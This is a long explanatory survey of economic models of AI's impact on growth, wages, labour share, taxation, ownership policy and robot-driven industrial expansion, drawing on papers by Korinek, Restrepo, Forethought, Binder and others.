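If thinking becomes cheap long before physical work does, the gains from cheap thinking will shrink. Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* illustrates this with a player trying to hit balls. A smarter player hits more of them, but some balls are out of reach no matter how smart the player is.

Kording and Marinescu turn this idea, which they call intelligence saturation, into a growth model with two sectors. Intelligence work is anything that people can do remotely. Physical work is everything else, including surgery and classroom teaching, which take plenty of thought but need someone in the room. Total output is

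Y = [τ · P^ρ + (1−τ) · I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where P is physical output, I is intelligence output and τ is the weight on the physical sector. The exponent ρ is another way to write the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). The baseline elasticity is 0.6, so ρ is about −0.67 and the two sectors are complements. This is the constant-elasticity formula with only two tasks.

Each sector combines capital with labour:

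P = [α_P · K_P^ρ_P + (1−α_P) · L_P^ρ_P]^(1/ρ_P)

I = [α_I^(1−ρ_I) · K_I^ρ_I + (1−α_I)^(1−ρ_I) · L_I^ρ_I]^(θ/ρ_I)

K_P is physical capital, K_I is AI, and L_P and L_I are the workers in the physical and intelligence sectors. The key quantity is α_I, the share of intelligence tasks that AI has taken over. In the physical sector, α_P is the weight on capital, and machines can't easily replace people (the elasticity of substitution is 0.6). Intelligence tasks can replace one another fairly easily (the elasticity is 2.2). The exponent θ, set at 0.94, makes intelligence output grow a little more slowly than its inputs.

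Suppose P and I both start at 1, τ is 0.2 and physical output stays fixed. Total output then depends on intelligence as follows:

| Intelligence output | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 |
| Unlimited | 11.2 |

The first tenfold increase more than quadruples output, while the third raises it by about a fifth. After that, the economy can grow only if physical production grows too.

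How soon this happens depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu chose τ for illustration, and as it rises from 0.1 to 0.35 in their tests, the ceiling on output falls from 32 times the original level to about 5. The elasticity matters even more. With ρ at −0.1, the upper end of their range, the ceiling is nearly ten million times the original level, so intelligence still saturates in theory but the limit would have no practical effect.

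Their evidence that the returns to intelligence level off in practice is suggestive at best. They point out that the highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than those just below them, that research yields less per researcher than it used to, and that chatbots have so far saved workers only a little time. But differences between people are tiny compared with a thousandfold increase in AI, and the small savings from chatbots could equally be due to slow adoption or the limits of early tools.

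### Wages when thinking is automated first

As AI takes over intelligence tasks, the people who did them move into physical work. This pushes wages down, because more people share the same tools and buildings and each one adds less. But cheap intelligence also pushes wages up by making physical work more valuable. For example, a builder gets more done with perfect plans and no delays.

In the baseline, where ρ and ρ_P are equal, the wage is proportional to

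(Y/β)^(1−ρ)

where β is the share of workers in the physical sector. Wages rise as long as output grows by a larger percentage than β does. If output doubles while β goes from 30% to 45%, wages rise by about 62%. If output triples while β goes from 30% to 100%, they fall by about 16%.

Solving the whole model with the baseline values, and with a fixed stock of AI, gives this path:

| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in physical sector | Output (start = 1) | Wage (start = 1) | Wages as share of output |
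|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 30% | 60% | 3.9 | 1.33 | 29% |
| 50% | 71% | 4.6 | 1.32 | 24% |
| 90% | 93% | 5.6 | 1.15 | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 5.8 | 1.07 | 16% |

Wages rise by a third and then lose most of the gain. Early pay rises would therefore be poor evidence that workers will do well later on. At the end, the average worker earns slightly more than at the start, but output has grown nearly sixfold and almost all of the increase goes to the owners of AI and physical capital. (The starting labour share is unrealistically high, because the intelligence sector begins with no capital at all.)

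The rise and fall in wages illustrates what could happen. Kording and Marinescu say they chose the values of both τ and α_P to produce it, and when τ is 0.35, wages rise throughout. Wages also fall less if physical capital grows, so the paper suggests subsidising investment in it, for example in construction and hospitality.

A growing stock of AI also helps workers. If the stock doubles every six months while automation takes five years, wages rise and then level off without falling. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. If it doubles every two years and online products can also easily replace physical ones, as when a recorded course replaces a teacher, wages fall for a time but have no upper limit in the long run.

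In the model, automation can lower wages only if it increases the share of workers in physical jobs, which can be checked against employment data. Kording and Marinescu read the study by Hampole and colleagues as evidence that this shift had not yet happened, since jobs such as food preparation became a smaller part of employment.

### If better AI also speeds up robotics

The model assumes AI can improve physical production only by directing it well. Robotics gives some reason to doubt this. Researchers built vision-language-action models by reusing models trained on text and images, and Figure has connected OpenAI's models to its robots to help them keep track of a job. AI can also write control software, design motors and build better simulators. If it does, physical production rises along with intelligence. In the example above, a hundredfold rise in intelligence multiplies output by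 8.7 when physical production stays the same. Output rises 15-fold if physical production also doubles, and 44-fold if it rises tenfold.

Kording and Marinescu reply that the boundary can move. Once robots can do a physical task, it joins the "machine domain", and whatever machines still can't do profitably makes up the "human domain", which limits output as before. The same mathematics applies, but the ceiling rises each time a task leaves the human domain, because that domain gets smaller. If physical work is 20% of the economy and robots take over half of it, the ceiling rises from 11 times the original output to 32 times. They accept that wages would fall to zero if machines could replace all labour, but they consider this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more so.

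The cost argument is the weaker part of this reply. It relies on the slow fall in the price of industrial arms, but some humanoids already sell for less than a used car. Their remaining problem is mostly limited ability, which is what AI is most likely to improve. Better models would not remove every delay, since somebody still has to make the motors and batteries and test the machines around people. Once intelligence is plentiful, the economy grows about as fast as physical production does, so growth depends heavily on how quickly factories can make robots and whether those robots can build more robots.

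## AGI: growth and wages when machines can do nearly all work

As long as some essential work needs people, the supply of people limits output and keeps wages up, but that scarcity ends at the AGI stage. The main models have broadly similar final states, in which a worker earns roughly what it would cost a machine to do the same job and most income goes to whoever owns the machines. They differ on whether wages rise first, whether any human work stays essential, and whether the economy grows by 4% or 18% a year.

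### Why wages can rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank every task by how much computation a machine needs to do it. Adding a column of numbers needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a great deal, although people find it easy. In their model, machines take over tasks in order, starting with those that need the least computation, and once a machine can do a task, one unit of capital does as much of it as one worker.

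The tasks are complements, as in the average-speed formula. If σ is one half and the level of technology is set to 1, output is given by

1/Y = Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital and L is the number of workers. The first term covers the automated tasks and the second covers the tasks that still need people. With ten units of capital for every worker, the formula gives:

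| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation has two opposite effects on wages. It uses plentiful machines for tasks that scarce workers used to do, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds workers into those remaining tasks, so each extra worker adds less. The first effect is larger until about 70% of tasks are automated, so wages rise. Beyond that, the second is larger and wages fall. At 91%, workers are no scarcer than machines, and from then on a worker earns the same as a unit of capital, even though only people do the last 9% of tasks.

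More capital can raise the wage again. If the country in the table doubles its capital when machines can do 90% of tasks, the wage rises from 1.2 to 3.9. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. Workers stay scarce only while capital per worker exceeds Φ/(1−Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do. This threshold is 9 when machines can do 90% of tasks and 99 when they can do 99%. At 100%, more investment doesn't raise the wage, because an extra machine no longer makes a worker more productive.

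### Four scenarios for the transition

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race. The two AGI scenarios use the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise about as fast as output |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
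| AGI in five years | All tasks | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail stays human | They collapse, then recover from about year nine |

Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual and eventually by 18% a year in both AGI scenarios. With the paper's starting values, the wage in the AGI scenarios ends up about 64% below its initial level and stays there while output doubles roughly every four years.

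The 18% growth rate depends on the assumption that each unit of capital produces half its value every year and loses a tenth to wear. If it produced three tenths of its value instead, long-run growth would be 8%. In the basic model, machines never get better than people at a task, so all the growth after AGI comes from adding more machines.

Wages can grow forever if the supply of difficult tasks never runs out and machines take them over slowly enough. With the paper's parameter values, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and collapse if the rate stays above 18%. Between those rates, wages keep rising but labour's share of income falls towards zero. (The paper prints the limit as one, but its production function gives zero.)

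The main uncertainty is whether difficult tasks will run out. The brain has finite computing power, which suggests that there is a most difficult task people can do and that machines could eventually do it too. Korinek and Suh answer the common objection that technology has always created new jobs by arguing that new jobs recombine old mental operations. Prompt engineering, for example, involves deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people could do long before chatbots existed.

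Society could also choose to reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing after full automation became possible. Scarce raw materials, by contrast, would hold wages down. If minerals receive 10% of income and their supply is fixed, capital can't keep growing, so wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years.

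In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (2023), Korinek gave business as usual and the two AGI scenarios each a probability of more than 10%. These probabilities were personal judgements, and they can't be refined using the model because it assumes a speed of automation rather than predicting one.

### Computing costs as a limit on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, instead starts with an economy that already has AGI and asks how it would use its computing power, which here includes the energy and equipment for physical work. AGI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, but some kinds may need a very large amount. Automating everything is therefore possible but not necessarily worthwhile.

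Restrepo's model divides work by whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't expand, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

Machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, even though the principle of comparative advantage suggests that people and machines should each specialise. If only people did some essential job, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and the economy would become increasingly lopsided. The economy does better when some computing power moves into that job, though people may go on doing it too.

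The price of computation then limits pay. Suppose that doing a nurse's work by machine takes computing power that would otherwise produce $40 worth of goods an hour. No hospital would pay a nurse more than $40 an hour, because the machine would be cheaper. Supplementary work that machines leave alone pays less than the computing power needed to automate it would cost, so nobody automates it.

This limit doesn't fall to zero, because computing power always has another use, but it doesn't rise with the economy. If each person's skills are counted as the computation needed to replace them, labour's share of income can be no larger than people's share of all computing power. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate of 10²¹ operations a second for the world's computers, and between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ for one brain. On those figures, eight billion people still have far more computing power than the world's computers,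 whose total would have to double 13 to 23 times to match them. Labour's share could then be at most 50%, and the next three doublings would lower that maximum to 33%, 20% and 11%.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce and be better off. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model doesn't contradict this, because the two papers start from different economies. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has only people, while Korinek and Suh start with workers whose machines already make them more productive, and who then lose the extra pay this brought them. In the table above, the wage after full automation is 1.0, the same as with no automation.

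In practice, workers in a no-AGI zone would need land, tools and materials, and would have to outbid AGI firms for them. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if other resources are scarce, although the combined income from wages and those resources would still rise. That helps people who own land more than people who only work, so the result is less reassuring for those with no property.

Another assumption is that enough computing power can make up for a missing "human touch". Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a tireless team of the world's best. Many people might not, but buyers sometimes value a service because a person provides it. If buyers always spent 10% of their income on things that only people could provide, such as live sport or a human judge, the labour share could not fall below 10%, and pay in those jobs would grow as fast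 as the economy.

The suddenness of the change would depend on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each kind of work only when it becomes worthwhile, and workers move to other work gradually. If computing power is plentiful but good methods are scarce, a breakthrough can let machines do a whole kind of work at once. Pay for a skill then drops suddenly when machines can do the last task that uses it, because workers with that skill have no other tasks to move to.

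### The case for slower growth

The growth Restrepo describes depends on automating everything essential, and economists who expect slower growth doubt that this will happen soon. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. These constraints can keep growth ordinary even through decades of automation.

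In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, long-run growth equals the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, divided by 1−σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If machines take over 1% a year and σ is 0.5, the economy grows by 2% a year. Growth of 10% would require automating 5% of the remaining tasks each year, or 7% with the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. A faster chatbot doesn't raise long-run growth in this scenario unless it takes over tasks that people still have to do.

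Research also has weak links. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model AI's economic effects up to 2030, including its effect on the discovery of ideas, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic. In their model, even if AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1%, because laboratories still need people for physical tasks and new ideas take time to accumulate. They describe this as a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out robots and some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

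### The case for explosive growth

Arguments for explosive growth rely on the same feedback as the RAND simulations of agents, in which extra output pays for more machine workers. If machines also do research, each one becomes more productive over time, and growth speeds up.

Several models quantify this loop. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, spending on computing power makes AI more capable, which leads to further spending and research. Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model represents the economy in more detail, including how much firms and households choose to invest and what it costs to expand quickly. In 2024, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped found Mechanize, reviewed the arguments about explosive growth. According to Karger and colleagues, the pair estimated a roughly 50% chance of it by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. They also thought that regulation, physical limits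 or unreliable AI might prevent it.

Explosive growth may not even require full automation. In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, output heads for infinity once

Γ > (1−Φ) · (1−θ)

where Γ is the automated share of research, Φ is the automated share of production and 1−θ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If 1−θ is 3.1, the estimate for the whole American economy in the 2020 version of Bloom and colleagues' study, and automation is equal in both sectors, the threshold is 76%.

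But this extension sets the elasticity between tasks to one, which removes the weak links and makes the gain from automation infinite. With an elasticity of one half, making 76% of the economy free and unlimited would raise output to about four times its old level if nobody changed jobs. As long as people still have to do something essential, the argument for slower growth is stronger, and most estimates of the elasticity support it.

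Once machines can do everything, the elasticity no longer matters, and the models differ in how they treat the growth of computing power. Restrepo takes it as given and finds fast, steady growth with no explosion, even when AGI does all the research. If computing power grows by 20% a year and ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, output grows by about 26% a year. Davidson's model and GATE instead let a richer economy buy more computing power.

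That change is enough to make growth explosive again. If a fixed share of output paid for new computing capacity in Restrepo's equations, each doubling of output would eventually take about 16% less time than the one before. Starting from a doubling time of four years, output would become infinite after about 26 years. Real output can't be infinite, so some other limit would have to slow growth first.

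Sceptics argue that limits on land, minerals, energy and construction would slow the economy well before output became enormous, and Korinek and Suh's model ends in stagnation when raw materials are fixed. Their opponents can reply that the physical limits are remote. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which leaves room for many doublings. In the near term, the limit probably depends on how fast factories can build chips, power stations and robots.

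The two camps overlap more than their reputations suggest. Aghion, Jones and Jones described both the weak links and the conditions under which output becomes infinite. Korinek has co-written one paper in which AI research adds little by 2030 and another, with Davidson and others, in which it causes an explosion. The camps disagree mostly about when the last essential human tasks will disappear, which economists can't predict from theory.

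### What economists and forecasters expect

Most economists expect growth much closer to the slow case. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The typical respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasts are about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

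The survey also described three levels of AI ability in 2030. With slow progress, AI is a good assistant that can do half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person one day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a person can drive. With rapid progress, it beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

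In their summary for the institute, Karger and colleagues report that economists put the probability of moderate progress at 47% and of rapid progress at 14%, which leaves 39% for slow progress. If progress is rapid, the economists expect growth of 3.5% a year, while the experts as a whole expect about 4%. In that case, the economists also expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would cause about half of that fall, or ten million lost jobs. They expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth.

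These are large changes, but America's economy grew that fast after the Second World War. The respondents gave slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and government responses as reasons for caution. They were much less certain about the rapid case than about the others.

The Anthropic paper shows how much depends on adoption. Its three scenarios are not forecasts, and it assigns them no probabilities. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the shares of work that each scenario assumes.

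| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Unemployment | Almost unchanged | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15% a year by 2030, about four times the rate economists expect if AI progresses rapidly. One reason for the gap is that the survey's rapid scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how long firms would take to use it, while the extreme scenario assumes that firms are already using it for nearly a third of all work. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, use and effects, and the median answers gave results close to the substantial scenario.

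Some prominent sceptics have become more worried about jobs. In July 2026 Acemoglu said that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade, according to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*. He was also among more than 200 economists, executives and researchers who urged governments that month to prepare for a change "larger than the Industrial Revolution", as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports. His concern about jobs is consistent with his low estimate for productivity, because jobs can disappear while output hardly rises if AI replaces many workers but is only slightly cheaper than they were.

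### Smaller shares and larger incomes

A falling labour share does not necessarily make workers poorer. In the extreme scenario, it falls from 60% to about 45% of GDP, but GDP is 32% higher than without AI, so total pay is almost the same as it would be without AI. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) extends the scenarios to ten years and finds that workers as a group lose only in the modest one, where AI lowers their share of GDP without adding much to output.

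The more automation reduces labour's share of GDP, the higher GDP must be to keep total pay unchanged. If the labour share fell to 30%, GDP would have to be twice as high as without AI, and if it fell to 6%, GDP would have to be ten times as high.

AI also shifts a lot of income between workers, which the total does not show. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs such as management, sales and office work is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34% higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Electricians do so well in the model because it has no robots. If robots arrived soon afterwards, many of those gains might not last.

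Restoring the total pay of cognitive occupations would cost about 9% of GDP. Korinek and colleagues argue that no government has ever compensated workers on that scale for technological change. Tabarrok thinks this is too gloomy, because an occupation can shrink without everyone in it having to retrain. Over ten years, many accountants will retire and young people will train as nurses instead. Governments have also paid out large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, but that was for a temporary emergency, and the loss here could be permanent.

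### Taxes and ownership

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. If a country taxes all wages at 25% and the labour share is 60%, the tax raises 15% of GDP. In the extreme scenario it raises only 11% of GDP, although GDP is so much larger that revenue hardly changes. The government could pay for its old programmes but not for ones whose costs grow with the economy, such as health care. At the end of Restrepo's path, wage taxes would raise almost nothing as a share of GDP.

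Tabarrok suggests moving taxes from wages to consumption. If workers do 45% of the consuming, each dollar of tax moved would lower their taxes by 55 cents, and moving 5% of GDP would lower them by 2.75% of GDP. Workers would gain less at first, because the owners of capital tend to save more of their income, so workers do more than 45% of the consuming.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI directly, with a surcharge on each use at the point of sale. This might be easier to collect than a tax on profits, which companies can move abroad. But a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers would avoid the surcharge, because there is no sale to tax. The tax would also slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, slowing automation can benefit workers but reduces the country's output by a growing share.

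Instead of taxing the owners of machines, a country could make more people owners. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, arrange the main proposals by how much control they give citizens:

- Universal basic income pays everyone cash. Citizens influence the companies that produce the income only by voting for governments that regulate them.
- A sovereign wealth fund owns shares for the public and passes on the dividends. The state can vote as a shareholder, even if a company moves abroad.
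- Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them.
- An extreme version would also let citizens physically switch off some of the machines they own, much as workers can go on strike.

Control matters because workers' political power comes partly from the economy's need for them. A state that no longer depended on its citizens' work or taxes might stop supporting them. Trammell and Ho take this risk seriously but point out that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the old. That is encouraging, but pensioners also vote in large numbers and have working relatives who expect pensions themselves.

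Ownership would matter even more if superintelligence removed the limit on firm size that Imas calls the "Coasian ceiling," because a few companies might then earn most of the income from capital.

### Policies for an uncertain transition

Nobody knows which scenario is coming, so a policy that works in several of them has an advantage. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) reach this conclusion after comparing how different combinations of growth, job loss and inequality would affect US federal debt. Korinek (2023) also recommends hedging, for instance by starting a small basic income that a government could raise later.

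Google DeepMind has made the most direct policy comparisons. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies by their effects on welfare and citizens' power, their feasibility, and how well they would last across scenarios. A DeepMind research paper with the same title assesses 24 measures for scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that needs no labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Several AI agents working together made this assessment, so the ranking is better as a starting point for debate than as evidence that the policies work.

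A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low and withdraws the payment as they earn more. With a guarantee of $15,000 for people with no earnings and a withdrawal rate of 40%, someone who earns $20,000 receives $7,000, and the payment ends at earnings of $37,500. The programme stays fairly small if AI changes little and expands automatically if pay collapses, without anyone having to prove that AI caused the loss. It is therefore more reliable than aid for particular occupations, which requires the government to predict correctly who will need it.

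Retraining suits only some scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 72% of economists supported it, compared with 37% for a universal basic income and 14% for a job guarantee. The public supported both broad and targeted measures. If progress is rapid, economists expect retraining to add about 2.8 million people to the labour force. Karger and colleagues cite a study which found that similar help, American aid for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade, shortened unemployment by more than a quarter of a year and raised recipients' total earnings by over $18,000. But retraining works only if there are jobs to train people for. It therefore suits the bout of automation, in which a long tail of human work survives, but not the two scenarios in which machines learn everything.

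Anthropic, which would profit from rapid automation, also matches its proposals to the degree of disruption. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* starts with more generous unemployment insurance and moves on to new taxes, basic income, wealth funds and shared equity if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels.

Waiting is a problem because the most durable policies take the longest to set up. Paying $15,000 to every American adult would cost about $4 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of GDP, just as revenue from taxes on wages was shrinking. A wealth fund's income, by contrast, would grow as people needed it more. If the fund owned a fifth of the country's capital, it would receive 8% of GDP with the capital share at 40%, 11% at 55%, and nearly 20% if the labour share approached zero. But the government would have to buy the fund's assets early, before investors became sure that AGI was coming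 and bid up the price.

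## Automated industry: how fast robots could build more robots

A country that doubled its factories today would lack the workers to staff the new ones. If machines could do the thinking and the physical work, they could mine the ore, make the steel and build the factories that make more machines, so industry would produce its own workforce. Its growth would then depend on how quickly its equipment could make more equipment. Supporters call the result an industrial explosion. A network of mines, mills and factories that together make everything they use would be enough, without any single robot being able to copy itself.

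Two detailed estimates put the doubling time of such an economy at around a year, compared with a few decades for physical output now. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made one in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made the other. He argues for it in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and gives the full calculation in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Both estimates start from the assumption that AI can already do people's cognitive work, though Binder thinks current systems are not close to that.

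### Forethought's three phases

AI-directed human labour comes first, because it needs no new robots. Workers carry cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them in real time, improves the production process and coordinates large projects. Forethought expects workers to become about twice as productive, better organisation to triple what firms produce, and office workers moving into manual jobs to double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would increase output twelvefold, which Forethought rounds to about tenfold. According to the summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, this gain would come within a few years.

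A tenfold increase in output looks too high. Binder reports in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that American factories at the 90th percentile of productivity produce about 50% more from the same inputs than the average factory in their industry. He thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps, since the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. That suggests better organisation would raise output by roughly 20%. Extra workers also add less when they share the same machines. If capital's share of income is one third, doubling both the number of workers and their productivity raises output about 2.5-fold. Including the 20% from better organisation, the total increase is about threefold.

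Once robots can replace people in physical work, factories become fully autonomous. Forethought estimates that, with today's physical technology, the number of robots could then double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

The last phase is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things can reproduce quickly. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought treats days or weeks as the lower limit on doubling time. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses a case for weekly doublings. The animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but fruit flies feed on what other organisms have made and produce only more fruit flies.

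Growth would speed up between these phases if robots became cheaper to make. Based on the history of other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their cost halves and their growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so some other limit would have to stop it. Forethought cautions that costs would have to fall as quickly for power stations and steel mills as for robots, or the slower industries would hold back the rest.

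### Two routes to a doubling time of one year

Forethought first compares what American factories produce in a year with the value of the equipment and buildings they use. It prints these figures as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, but both should be in trillions. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts all private equipment and structures in its American data at about $27 trillion, so $5.4 trillion is a plausible amount for manufacturing. The paper also prints the formula upside down. The doubling time is the value of the capital divided by the value added each year, so

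5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought shortens the estimated time for robots to build more robots to a year or less because AI could run factories better. It expects the benefit of running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of the robots that replace workers.

The other method is to calculate how long a robot takes to earn back its cost. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, which makes its work worth $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. (The paper mistakenly inverts this formula too.) New factories would take longer and cost more to build, but cheap AI would replace expensive engineers. After adjusting for these factors, Forethought again estimates about a year. It gives this method less weight, and the appendix concludes more vaguely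 with "a few years".

Binder's version has a cheaper robot. If a $30,000 robot replaces labour that costs $30 an hour and works around the clock, it saves $720 a day and pays for itself in 42 days, or six weeks. The result depends heavily on its price and speed:

| Price of robot | As fast as a person | A quarter as fast | A tenth as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 6 weeks | 5.5 months | 14 months |
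| $100,000 | 4.6 months | 18 months | 3.8 years |

Today's robots mostly belong in the two right-hand columns, and they can't yet do most jobs at any speed. The calculation also leaves out repairs, installation and computing. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a server that replaces over a hundred workers pays for itself in about a week, but the paper's figures of $425,000 per server and 130 workers at $70,000 a year give 17 days. The $30 wage is also temporary, because as robots multiplied, the value of an hour's work would fall towards the cost of having a robot do it.

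Even if robots pay for themselves quickly, their number may take longer to double. An owner who has earned $30,000 from one robot can buy another only if a factory has the capacity to build it, and that factory needs steel, motors and electricity from suppliers that are also trying to expand. To estimate how fast the whole system can grow, economists have to count all the equipment in it.

### An economy with one good

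Suppose an economy makes a single good that serves as both material and machinery. Let a be the materials that go into each unit of output, b the capital needed to produce one unit a year, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. If the economy reinvests everything it makes, then

growth = (1−a)/b − d

Take a = 0.5, b = 0.65 and d = 0.07. Half of each unit remains after replacing the materials. Since a unit of yearly capacity needs 0.65 units of capital, that half pays for 0.77 units of new capacity. Subtracting 0.07 for wear leaves growth of 0.70 a year. New capacity starts producing more capacity at once, so the growth compounds continuously and output doubles in 0.69/0.70 years, or about one year. (The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.)

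Human labour doesn't appear in the formula. Robots are part of b, and their electricity is part of a. The doubling time depends much more on the amount of capital than on how long that capital lasts. Doubling b lengthens it to 2.2 years, while doubling d lengthens it only to 1.1 years.

Forethought's manufacturing figures fit the same formula because value added is output minus materials. Dividing 2.6 by 5.4 gives 0.48 for (1−a)/b. With 7% wear, the doubling time is about 1.7 years.

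### Binder's calculation for 402 industries

A real economy makes many goods, and each industry needs a different mix of them. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record what every industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and Binder's full calculation uses 398 of them. Other government data show what equipment and buildings each industry has and how quickly they wear out.

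The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate such an economy can sustain. If machine-making grew faster than steelmaking, it would soon run out of steel, so in the long run every industry has to grow at the same rate. The task is to find the mix of industries that makes this shared rate as high as possible. In symbols,

g · B · x = (I − A − D) · x

where g is the growth rate and x lists the output of each industry. A, B and D are tables of the materials, capital and replacement parts that each industry needs per unit of output, and I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. With only one industry, this reduces to the formula above.

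Binder adds the costs and delays one at a time. The table gives the doubling time in years after each step:

| Added at each step | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, stopping for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to deliver | 1.5 | 1.2 |
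| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The doubling time of about one year applies to an economy that reinvests everything it makes. Binder argues that competition would push countries and companies to reinvest most of what they make, and calculates that reinvesting half would still give a doubling time of 20 months.

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from about 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. Robots account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. The six-week payback has little effect on the result. Even if robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times the computing power, the doubling time with plants running day and night would rise only from 0.9 to 1.5 years, before the later steps in the table.

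Computing could matter more than that test suggests. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the plausible range for the estimate he relies on spans a factor of 10,000. In a reply to readers, he accepts that a thousandfold higher computing cost could slow growth considerably, but he expects costs to fall quickly.

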